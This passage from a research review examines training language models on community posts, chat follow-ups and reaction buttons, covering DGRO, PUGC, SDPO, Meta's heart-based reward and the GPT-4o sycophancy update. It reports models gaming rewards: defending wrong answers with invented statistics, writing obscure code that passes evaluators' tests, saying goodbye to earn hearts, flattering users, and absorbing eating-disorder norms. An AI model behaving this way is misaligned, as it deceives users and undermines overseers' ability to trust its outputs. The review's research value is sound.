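To check the LLM judges, Gerard and Volkova had three experts per community evaluate 200 examples. The experts agreed with one another only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and the judges matched the experts' majority choice 78% of the time. But the experts compared a model's reply with a real member's, while the win rates compare two models' replies. Telling a model from a person may well be easier than choosing between two models trained on the same posts, so the 78% doesn't show that the judges are reliable in the comparison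 with fine-tuning.

Goyal and colleagues give another reason for caution. They found that GPT-4o was still poor at recognising which comments a subreddit valued when given three labelled examples from it, which raised its AUROC by only 0.02. Gerard and Volkova's judges had a real reply from the community, which probably helped them judge tone, but it is less clear whether it helped them judge what the members value.

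### From accepted to preferred to good

DGRO treats the posts that survive in a community as evidence of what its members prefer, but a post may survive because nobody moderated it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (Park, Seering and Bernstein, 2022) estimated how many comments on 97 popular subreddits broke rules that nearly all of those subreddits enforce, such as rules against personal attacks and bigotry. Classifiers flagged suspicious comments and crowd workers confirmed the violations. Moderators had removed about 5% of violating comments in 2016 and 10% in 2020. Misogynistic slurs and inflammatory political claims were the most likely to stay up.

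Engagement is a stronger sign of acceptance than survival, but it is also ambiguous. A Twitter post that draws fifty angry corrections has the same reply count as one that draws fifty messages of thanks.

Gerard and Volkova's test on SHP shows that the comments voters prefer tend to be more typical of the forum's surviving comments than the losing comments are. It doesn't settle whether accepted posts are preferred posts, because SHP leaves out rejected posts and the pool they used to estimate density included both winning and losing comments. A more direct test would check whether posts that moderators kept have a higher density than posts they removed.

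Typicality may predict votes because people like familiar text. Text is typical, in this sense, if a language model without alignment training gives it a high probability. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for this bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of responses that raters judged equally correct, the more typical response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. If Reddit readers share this taste, some of density's success comes from the bias $b$ and not from the quality $q$.

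A preference for typical answers becomes harmful when the typical answer is wrong. Suppose 149 of the 150 nearest accepted replies recommend the same useless remedy, and the other, from a doctor, objects to it. If the two kinds of reply lie far apart, a candidate that repeats the remedy gets an average kernel value of 149/150, while one that repeats the objection gets 1/150. DGRO would train the model to recommend the remedy. It cannot distinguish correct unusual replies from incorrect ones.

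Rewarding typicality also tends to make a model's answers more alike. Zhang and colleagues add a typicality bonus with weight $\alpha$ to the reward and show that, among equally good answers, RLHF then leads to

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. If $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, the exponent is 3, and an answer that was twice as likely as an equally good alternative becomes eight times as likely. They measure typicality against general text, not one community's posts, but a reward for density should have a similar effect. Gerard and Volkova plotted replies from one eating-disorder forum and saw DGRO's replies spread among the real ones without bunching together. They present the plot only as an illustration, so how much the method narrows a model's output remains unmeasured.

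Even a perfect record of what members prefer wouldn't show what is good for them. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) argues that nobody can work out what ought to be done only by studying what people do, because people can be mistaken. It gives three reasons to distrust preferences inferred from behaviour. People sometimes want things that harm them, for instance because of an addiction. They also have preferences, some of them malicious, about how others should live. And people who have had few opportunities may have learned to want less than they deserve. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) takes a milder position, treating preferences as useful evidence about people's values but not as the target of alignment.

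All three problems could arise in an eating-disorder forum. Members may welcome fasting advice because they are ill, criticise others for eating, or stop hoping to recover. A reply that encouraged them could be relevant and authentic, and the LLM judges' criteria didn't include safety.

### How readily a model learns a harmful norm

In *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, Chu, He and colleagues (2024) trained copies of Llama 3 to imitate six Twitter communities that discussed food and body image. They identified the communities by who retweeted whom, and used up to 10,000 tweets from each. An expert on eating disorders compared 300 tweets from the trained models with tweets from a model without this training that had examples in its prompt, and found the trained model's tweet truer to the community in 248 cases.

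Chu and colleagues also gave each trained model a questionnaire that clinicians use to screen people for eating disorders, and used the most common of 50 answers to each question. Higher scores mean more worry about weight and shape. The model trained on the community that promotes eating disorders scored 45.0 and the one trained on keto and diet tweets scored 33.3, and both met the other three criteria for high risk. The model trained on tweets by critics of diet culture scored 13.3 and met none of those three. These models had learned more than a writing style, since the questionnaire asked about attitudes and behaviour.

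This experiment used plain imitation rather than density. DGRO would probably learn such a norm at least as well, because it trains the model to prefer common replies, while imitation training also copies unusual ones.

Gerard and Volkova acknowledge that DGRO reproduces harmful norms and misinformation, and say that any correction has to come from outside the signal, through data filtering or safety measures added afterwards. A standard toxicity filter wouldn't be enough. In Chu and colleagues' data, the tweets that scored as most toxic on automated measures came from the community opposed to eating disorders. Its members were angry, while people promoting anorexia can be polite and supportive. Goyal and colleagues found that low toxicity was slightly worse than chance at predicting which comments a subreddit valued, with an AUROC of 0.45. Filtering out harmful advice requires someone who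 knows what is harmful in that field, such as the clinicians who worked with Gerard and Volkova.

Like DGRO, a fine-tuned model copies harmful norms, and outside annotators may misunderstand a community altogether. These points in DGRO's defense are a good argument for learning tone and manner from a community's own posts, but a much weaker one for medical advice, where factual errors matter more than sounding like an outsider.

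### Where Gerard and Volkova would not use it

Gerard and Volkova warn that acceptance isn't consent. They also point out that the data contains no trace of people who read without posting or of members who have left. If moderators drove a minority out of a forum, its archive would show broad agreement. Coordinated groups could also distort the record deliberately.

The DGRO paper advises against using the method generally or across a whole platform, since it could entrench dominant norms and hide disagreement. Without a community's consent, clear governance and a way for people to object, the paper considers DGRO a tool for analysis that isn't ready to deploy. It also recommends that developers consult the people affected before using DGRO for mental-health forums.

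The DGRO paper describes the method as suited to stable communities that have established norms, enough posts, and values compatible with the model's purpose. Small, polarised, fast-changing or harmful communities still need explicit human supervision. These conditions exclude many of the groups the method was supposed to help, because informal and marginal communities are often small or unsettled. DGRO may save the cost of labelling thousands of pairs, but someone outside the community still has to judge whether its values are acceptable, because that can't be determined from its archive.

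### Using one person's text as the reference

*Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content* (Tan, Li et al., 2025) also derives preference pairs from text written for other purposes. Its method, PUGC, starts with one piece of writing, such as a book review. A language model writes a question that the text might answer, then checks that the text contains enough information to answer it. The model being trained writes several answers to the question. A reward model scores them using the original text as a reference, and the best and worst answers become a preference pair for DPO.

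PUGC therefore measures agreement with one relevant text, whereas DGRO measures resemblance to many. The doctor's lone objection to the useless remedy would count in full for the question generated from that objection. But the 149 posts recommending the remedy would produce up to 149 pairs, so a popular mistake could still dominate the training data. PUGC also doesn't require any sign that a community accepted the text, so its "implicit preferences" are those of whoever wrote it, not of a community.

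Tan and colleagues used about 60,000 texts from Dolma, a large public collection that includes web pages, Stack Exchange posts and computer code. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's own and adjusts the score for length. For comparison, they trained the same model on questions from UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset.

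| Source of the questions | Reference text for the reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | | 17.1% |
| UltraFeedback | None | 26.6% |
| User-written texts | None | 31.1% |
| User-written texts | The text behind the question | 35.9% |
| User-written texts | A random text | 16.7% |

PUGC's advantage over UltraFeedback is 9.4 percentage points. About half comes from the questions alone, perhaps because they resemble AlpacaEval's questions more closely than UltraFeedback's do. The reference text accounts for the other 4.8 points. Replacing it with a random text eliminated the whole benefit of training, but filtering the texts for quality made little difference. These results suggest that the reward model uses the text mainly to check answers, which is useful but not clearly a way to learn what people prefer.

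A small test with people supports giving the reward model a reference. Two graduate students chose between pairs of answers, and the reward model agreed with their shared choices 65% of the time with the reference and 57% without it. Results also depend heavily on the choice of reward model. PUGC's win rate was only 16.1% with Skywork, which does well on standard tests but wasn't trained to use references. The paper gives 30.9% for Skywork with UltraFeedback questions, but it lists the same win rates and answer length for a different PUGC experiment, so one of the entries is probably a copying mistake.

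PUGC can also adapt to a subject. A version trained on Goodreads reviews had a 7% higher win rate on questions about books than the version trained on general text. On BigGen Bench, which grades written answers from 1 to 5, PUGC's largest gain was in understanding other people's beliefs and feelings, from 3.66 to 4.30.

The safety results are mixed. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, PUGC scored about the same as the original model, and adding 1,000 unsafe texts to the training material lowered its score only slightly. But on BigGen Bench, where the model writes a safe answer instead of picking one, its safety score fell from 3.75 to 3.20. Training on UltraFeedback lowered it to 3.22, so the drop wasn't specific to user-written text. PUGC's score on TruthfulQA also fell, from 52.3 to 42.8. Tan and colleagues suggest that alignment training generally causes this drop, but they report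 no TruthfulQA score for the UltraFeedback version to confirm this.

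## Feedback in the messages users send to chatbots

Chatbot logs, unlike forum archives, record users' reactions to a model's own answers. Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about whether users' follow-up messages are too noisy to help train a model.

### Finding feedback in a million conversations

Don-Yehiya and colleagues started with the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats with 25 models. They removed those that were offensive or not in English, and found 101 instances of naturally occurring feedback in 77 of the remaining 223. The examples in the table are illustrations in which a user has asked for a 100-word summary of a report.

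| Type of feedback | Example | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Summarise the report in 100 words." | 37 |
| Points out an error and corrects it | "No, I wanted 100 words, and this is 300." | 18 |
| Points out an error without correcting it | "That's not right." | 13 |
| Asks for a missing clarification | "And what did it find about costs?" | 24 |
| Expresses approval | "Great, thank you!" | 9 |

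Approval is rare, probably because thanking a chatbot doesn't get the user a better answer.

To search the whole collection, the researchers gave Mixtral, an open language model, a description of the five types of feedback and prompted it to quote every passage that fitted one. On the conversations they had already labelled, it quoted 134 passages, of which 58 were genuine feedback, and it missed about four in ten of the real cases. In one passage it quoted wrongly, a user who had asked how the chatbot worked went on to ask whether they could build one at home, which is a new question rather than feedback. Across the million conversations, Mixtral returned 173,859 instances. At the same error rate, about 75,000 of them would be genuine.

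Don-Yehiya and colleagues then trained three models on about 8,400 answers that users had praised. A human annotator preferred the largest, Mistral-7B, to the same model without this training in 77% of comparisons. But the original model had not been trained to chat, so training on almost any conversations would have improved it. With GPT-4 as the judge, the model trained on praised answers beat the original in 78% of comparisons, and one trained on the same number of random chats did so in 75%, so the praise apparently added about three percentage points. Adding complaints as negative examples, with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, raised the win rate from 78% to 79%.

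*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) turned users' complaints into preference data. GPT-4 searched WildChat for dissatisfied users, summarised what each one wanted and wrote a new answer to match. Pairing each new answer with the one that had drawn the complaint produced 20,281 preference pairs. GPT-4 agreed with human labels more closely on satisfaction (Cohen's kappa of 0.69) than on dissatisfaction (0.50), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

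### The objection that the messages are too noisy

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found problems with detecting feedback, trusting praise and learning from complaints. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, then asked GPT-4o-mini to do the same. With their improved prompt, the model found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged did contain some. It correctly judged whether a message was feedback 42% of the time. Most of the messages were feedback, so answering "yes" every time would have been more accurate. People found the task much easier, and two annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.70.

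Estimates of how common feedback is also vary widely. For *WildFeedback*, GPT-4 detected signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in 13% of WildChat's multi-turn conversations. When Liu and colleagues read 34 WildChat conversations themselves, they labelled 30 of the 34 second messages as feedback. Missed cases may explain some of the gap, but the definitions also differ. Liu and colleagues count a request to label a chart's axis as feedback because it implies that the first chart was incomplete, while others might consider it the next step in the task.

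Praise is a doubtful sign of a good answer. In both LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, according to an automated measure. Liu and colleagues read through them and found that users tended to praise a model for going along with improper requests. In many of the praised exchanges in LMSYS-Chat-1M, users were trying to make the model break its rules and praised it to encourage it to continue. A developer who trained on these exchanges would be undoing the model's safety training.

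The problem seems to depend on why people used the chatbot. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a site where people test chatbots, while WildChat's users mostly wanted help with everyday tasks. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise had the highest average quality of any group. Complaints were less suspect because few came from users the model had refused to help. Refusals made up less than 3% of responses in every group.

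Liu and colleagues therefore focused on complaints and tested whether their content was useful. They took 20,000 conversations containing a user complaint from each collection. They had GPT-4o-mini answer the original requests again, either from scratch or given the old answer and the complaint, then trained two older models to imitate the new answers. GPT-4 scored the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly simple questions written by people, and on 500 longer, harder questions from real users, taken from WildBench.

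| Conversations | Model | MT-Bench: from scratch | MT-Bench: with complaint | WildBench: from scratch | WildBench: with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Vicuna-7B | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Mistral-7B | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat | Vicuna-7B | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat | Mistral-7B | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped in three of four cases on MT-Bench and hurt in all four on WildBench. Learning from complaints left Vicuna below the 26.0 it had scored on WildBench before any of this training. Complaints also weren't a good way to choose requests for training. On WildBench, training on new answers to randomly chosen requests worked at least as well as using new answers to requests that had led to complaints.

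One explanation Liu and colleagues offer is that WildBench's questions already state clearly what the user wants. A model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow such instructions less closely. The training method makes this plausible. Suppose someone asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it isn't vegan. The model learns to give the revised, vegan recipe in response to the original request, which didn't mention vegan food. That would be the wrong answer for most people who ask for a pasta recipe.

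### The reply that judges miss the improvement

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that feedback improves answers but that the usual way of evaluating them hides the improvement. They first had a language model discard complaints that wouldn't apply to other people asking the same question, such as one about vegan pasta. This left 47.9% of the complaints. A human reviewer checked a sample of these decisions and agreed with 86% of them. Liu and colleagues trained without such a filter, so perhaps half of their revised answers taught the model to treat one person's wishes as a general rule.

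The researchers then took 1,000 real complaints and had two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, revise each criticised answer with and without the complaint. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision resolved the issue. In a separate test, it acted as an LLM judge and chose the better of the two revisions without access to the complaint. The last column of the table covers only the cases where just the revision made with the complaint resolved the issue. A judge that detected the improvement would choose that revision every time.

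| Source of the error | Model revising | Resolved without feedback | Resolved with feedback | Judge chose the only answer that resolved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real conversations | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |
| Planted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted errors | Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |

A model planted small errors in good answers, such as swapping a cause and its effect or leaving out a crucial step, and also wrote the feedback. The paper also gives the small model's results in this row as 49.2% and 80.8%. Telling the models exactly what to fix helped most, but just saying that the answer was wrong raised Gemini's success rate by 3 percentage points and Qwen's by 10.

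The judge seems less reliable on errors that it couldn't have fixed itself. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it chose the corrected answer 88% of the time if it could fix the same error without feedback, and 72% if it needed feedback. Revisions made without feedback also changed style more often and substance less often, and the judge apparently favored the style changes. If this is right, the judge is most likely to undervalue user feedback when it is most useful, because that feedback contains information that neither the model nor the judge has.

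*WildFeedback* gives an earlier hint of the same problem. GPT-4 often rated an ordinary answer above one written to fit the user's stated preferences, until Shi and colleagues gave it those preferences as a checklist.

The figures from real conversations are less reliable than they look. When people checked the decisions about which issues a revision had resolved, the kappa was 0.81 for planted errors but 0.24 for real complaints. Real complaints have no known right answer, so the check tests whether the revision addressed what the user said, which favors a model that has read the complaint. A revision would count as a success even if the user was mistaken and the model gave in. The 34% and 54% figures have the same weakness because this check selected the cases behind them, so some of the judge's apparent mistakes may have been correct decisions.

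The planted errors are firmer evidence that LLM judges miss real corrections, since the judge failed to choose Gemini's only corrected answer in 45% of cases. But they provide little evidence of how often users are right, because the feedback on them was accurate by design.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues' reply answers only part of the objection, because they revised answers but didn't train a model on them. The reply casts doubt on one comparison by Liu and colleagues, in which a reward model that couldn't see the complaint preferred the answer that used the complaint only 19% of the time. It is less convincing against the WildBench results, because the same GPT-4 judge that recorded losses there recorded gains on MT-Bench. A general bias against the effects of feedback therefore can't fully explain the losses.

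### Two ways to train on the messages

The method of Kleine Buening and colleagues doesn't need to decide which messages are feedback. In self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), the model rereads its own answer after seeing how the user responded. Let $x$ be the conversation so far, $y$ the model's answer and $o$ the user's next message. For each token $y_i$ (a word or part of a word) in the answer, the method computes

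$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it. The numerator is the probability the model would have given that token if it had known what the user was about to say. Training makes a token more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model says YES and then adds that water is wet, and the user objects to the extra words. Given the objection, YES is still a likely start, but the words after it are unlikely. If the probability of "water" falls from 0.2 to 0.02, its $A_i$ is −2.3, and the model learns to stop sooner. When the next message is unrelated to the answer, the probabilities with and without it are nearly equal, so the model learns almost nothing. This is how the method handles noise.

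Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 of the conversations selected for *WildFeedback* and separately on 14,000 conversations drawn at random from WildChat. Higher scores are better throughout.

| Test | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
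| Arena-Hard v2, mathematics and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge and reasoning) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small, but an LLM judge's preferences can't explain all of them, because IFEval uses a program to check whether an answer meets requirements such as a word limit. The gains also didn't come from imitating the answers in the logs, which older ChatGPT models had written. Training the smaller Qwen3-4B to imitate those answers cut its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, whereas SDPO raised it to 46.1. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) reports a similar pattern for its own method. Training on real chats improved results on AlpacaEval and IFEval but left MMLU-Pro largely unchanged, perhaps because the chats contained few tasks like those in MMLU-Pro.

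SDPO depends on the model's judgement of the user's message. If a user wrongly insists that a correct date is an error and the model defers to them on rereading, the correct date becomes less likely. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, SDPO maximises the particular user's hidden reward, which includes any wish to hear something untrue. In a test with simulated users, the model adapted to one user's taste within 50 exchanges and reversed course soon after that taste flipped. Such adaptation is useful for adjusting tone but worrying when it changes factual answers. The researchers acknowledge that the method can't tell well-meant messages from manipulative ones.

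Jin and colleagues turn conversations into preference pairs and train on them with DPO. Both versions of their method use a persona, which is a written summary of the user's tastes drawn from past chats. In the first version, the model rewrites an answer using the user's follow-up message, and the rewrite becomes the preferred answer in the pair. In the second, which doesn't need a follow-up, the model writes 64 answers to a request, a reward model scores them using the persona, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the pair.

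They tested both on Llama-3.1-8B, alongside versions that did not take the user into account. An LLM judge with access to the user's earlier chats compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's original answers.

| Training | Preferred to ChatGPT's original answer | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Rewrites from scratch | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Rewrites guided by the user's message | 52.0% | 35.2% |
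| Reward model without a persona | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Reward model with a persona | 51.3% | 77.9% |

Most of the improvement came from steps that didn't use what the user had said. Using the message added 5.7 percentage points on the test designed around individual users, and the persona added 3.4, but neither added a full point on AlpacaEval. In a small study, ten people preferred the two trained models to the original Llama about three quarters of the time. They didn't compare the trained models with the versions that ignored the user, so their votes don't show how much the feedback contributed.

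Without quality filtering, the rewrites produced only about a tenth as much improvement on the user-based test. The filter uses a reward model to discard rewrites that score lower than the original answer. If reward models share the blind spot that Don-Yehiya and colleagues found in LLM judges, the filter may discard some corrections that only the user could have supplied.

Jin and colleagues raised the average score on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%, but this is their least informative result about real users. They had no public dataset of people correcting a chatbot's mathematics, so they simulated users from a dataset in which people had marked the faulty steps in solutions. The simulated users always complained about a real error. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* found that 97% of the feedback in one simulated dataset was relevant, diagnostic, specific and actionable,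 and that real feedback met this standard less often.

*WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on real conversations without annotated preference pairs, reports the most encouraging result on correctness. Its models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, outperformed much larger conventional reward models and did particularly well on tests of whether an answer is correct. The paper attributes this to users complaining about answers that are long but wrong, which they can do only if they notice the error.

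### Errors that users can't see

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured what happens when a model trains on approval from people who miss some of its errors. In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, and they earned more for correct judgments.

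The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. The Chatbot Arena version is a direct test of community feedback. For programming, there were too few human ratings to train a reward model. The researchers instead rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly relied on a couple of simple tests of their own. The false approval rate in the table is the share of wrong answers that people accepted as right.

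| Task and reward | Change in approval | False approval before | False approval after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely changed. Mostly, the models had become better at making wrong answers convincing. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which revealed the mistake. Afterwards it defended one answer throughout, using invented statistics or selective quotation. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, and faulty programs now often passed all of them. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The version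 from before training passed 58% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so carelessness doesn't explain this. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, the models were correct more often and misled people far less often, so the problem was the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

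The experiment used 7-billion-parameter models that are now old, and the evaluators worked under time limits. They would have caught more errors with an hour and a reference book. But few chatbot users spend that long checking an answer, and unlike the evaluators, they aren't paid a bonus for being right.

Some users send follow-up messages after trying an answer out, which gives these messages an advantage over ratings based only on reading the answer. Someone whose program crashes will usually mention it, even if the code looked convincing. The ability of follow-up messages to correct a model may therefore depend on whether its failures become visible before the conversation ends.

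Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested both situations with simulated users. A small model did 30 tasks a day and trained each night on those that a second model judged successful from the user's request and reaction alone. In an online shop, where the simulated customer knew whether the purchase was right, the main obstacle was politeness, because the second model counted warm thanks for trying as success. In three of five runs, one to three such mistakes on the first night were enough to make the shopping model buy almost nothing.

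Kongsilp then had the second model first check whether a reaction was a clear verdict. The model misclassified 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as success, down from 15.8%, but it also recognised fewer genuine acceptances. For two weeks, four of five runs stayed close to a model trained on the true outcomes, but they declined to a much lower level by day 60. The cause is unknown. The lessons were still mostly correct, but there were only about two a day.

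Interpreting users' messages more accurately didn't help in the other test, a customer-service desk where the agent's actions changed a database that the customer couldn't see. One customer asked the agent to cancel all their flights and thanked it warmly, although it hadn't completed the task. The second model correctly classified such customers as satisfied, but 80% of the conversations it chose for training were failures.

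When trained on simulated customers' reactions, the larger of the two agents, with 1.7 billion parameters, fell from completing 23% of its test tasks to 4% after 30 days. Training on the true outcomes also lowered its score, to 13%, and the difference between the two methods wasn't statistically significant with three runs of each. The difference was clear only on airline tasks, where the agent completed 35% after training on true outcomes and 2% after training on customers' reactions. Larger models would fail less often, leaving fewer failures for customers to approve of by mistake, and real customers may be less polite than simulated ones.

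Kongsilp recommends learning from a user's verdict only where the user could check the result, and adding verifiable signals everywhere else. Such signals might include returned goods and cancelled bookings. A traveller who thanks an agent for cancelling a flight will eventually find out if it was never cancelled, but by then the agent may already have been trained on the thank-you message.

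## Reaction buttons in Meta AI and ChatGPT

With a reaction button, developers don't have to search users' messages for feedback, because each tap is attached to a particular reply. But a tap, like an upvote, doesn't show why the user gave it. Meta and OpenAI have both trained chatbots on such reactions and published what happened when people used those chatbots.

### Why Meta chose the heart

Meta AI users give a heart, the Love reaction, to about 0.1% of messages. To decide which button to train on, Han and colleagues checked how well hearts, thumbs up and thumbs down on a user's first day predicted whether that user would still be active 8 to 14 days later. They controlled for several factors, such as how many prompts the user sent that first day.

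A 10-percentage-point rise in a user's rate of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same rise in thumbs up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs down with 7% lower odds. The team chose hearts because of this stronger association, and because they were common enough in total and easy to interpret as positive.

The link to retention is weaker than it sounds. When only 0.1% of messages get a heart, a rise of 10 percentage points is a hundred times the usual rate. The largest gain Meta later achieved was from 0.1% to 0.128%. If the analysis counted hearts per message and hearts caused people to stay, that gain would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%. Also, people who enjoy the product probably both leave hearts and come back, whatever any single reply was like.

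### Predicting hearts

The reward model, called P[Love], estimates the probability that a reply will get a heart. Han and colleagues built it from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and trained it on a million examples. Each contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the chatbot's reply and a label. They raised the share of examples with hearts to 10%, because a model could be right 99.9% of the time at the natural rate by always predicting no heart. Every reply without a heart counted as a negative example, although most users who like a reply probably press nothing.

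On 5,000 later conversations, P[Love] reached an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the karma reward model. Hearts cluster in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so some of this accuracy may come from recognising the kind of conversation. Recognising it doesn't help to rank replies to the same message, just as knowing the subreddit's name doesn't in *KARMA*.

Han and colleagues tested whether labels on single replies can teach a reward model to rank replies. They took pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data, kept one reply from each pair at random and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap shrank as the data grew. But choosing replies at random spreads the good and bad labels evenly over every kind of prompt. The experiment therefore doesn't reproduce the imbalance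 in Meta AI's data, where a cheerful chat gets far more hearts than a tax question.

A test on whole chatbots is more convincing. The team had ten earlier versions of its chatbot, none of them trained directly on hearts, answer the same 10,000 prompts. Each version's average P[Love] score correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often real users gave hearts when they tried it. Because the prompts were the same, P[Love] must reflect something in the replies rather than differences between conversations. Ten versions is a small sample, but even the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the correlation would be about 0.80.

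P[Love] predicts heart reactions well, but Han and colleagues found it poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones. They expected it to improve only tone and style.

### Three chatbots in front of real users

Meta then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 chatbot. All three used a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3, both based on annotators' judgements. They differed in the weight of the Love reward, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. At each step the chatbot wrote four replies to a prompt, and training moved it towards the one with the highest reward, subject to a KL penalty.

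Each reward had its own set of prompts, so replies to the Love prompts seem to have been compared only by their Love scores, with no helpfulness score.

Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each. The table combines results from real users with the team's offline tests.

| Measure | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
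| Change in Love reactions | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies on safety prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A 28% increase is about 280 extra hearts per million prompts. The 95% interval is 19% to 37% for this gain and 1% to 19% for the smaller one. Both intervals are calculated as if every prompt were independent, but one user can leave many hearts, so the smaller gain is less certain than its interval suggests.

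P[Love] remained a good predictor after the chatbots were trained to increase it. Its average score rose by 18% and 33%, and both figures lie within the intervals for the actual increase in how often users pressed the heart.

The paper describes the loss of helpfulness as 4% with a Love reward weight of 0.1 and 16% with a weight of 0.3. These percentages mean little, because only differences between Bradley-Terry scores are meaningful. The differences of 0.07 and 0.25 points imply that annotators would prefer the version without the Love reward about 52% of the time over the version with weight 0.1, and about 56% of the time over the one with weight 0.3. The loss is modest, although it was measured with a reward model rather than human ratings.

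The new versions sounded more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their replies hardly changed in length. Among the most common uses, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where a user may want comfort more than an honest opinion.

### Why goodbyes earned hearts and refusals lost them

People often leave a heart on the last message of a pleasant conversation, which may be a farewell, even if an earlier reply earned it. In Meta's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. P[Love] learned this association, and the chatbot could exploit it by saying goodbye at any time. In one example, a user typed gibberish several times and the version with weight 0.3 kept saying goodbye. Both versions trained on hearts also ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as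 the version without the Love reward.

The goodbyes can't have produced much of the gain. If messages with "bye" kept getting hearts at twice the average rate, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase the overall heart rate by about 2%, and the measured increase was 28%. Most of the extra hearts probably came from the warmer tone. Goodbyes are the easiest side effect to count because, unlike unearned praise, they can be found by searching for a word.

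Refusals had the opposite association with hearts, because someone who asks for dangerous instructions is unlikely to leave one when the chatbot declines and may well leave one when it complies. P[Love] therefore gave low scores to some entirely appropriate refusals. Filtering these cases out of the training data with a small safety classifier barely helped, so Han and colleagues kept the data and relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

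That reward seems to have offset most, but not all, of the bias. Unsafe replies rose by about 1.4 percentage points in both versions, as one would expect if hearts discourage refusals. The paper gives no margin of error, so the rise could also be due to chance.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a chatbot with a similar problem to far more people when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries's New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), reports that when one user mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

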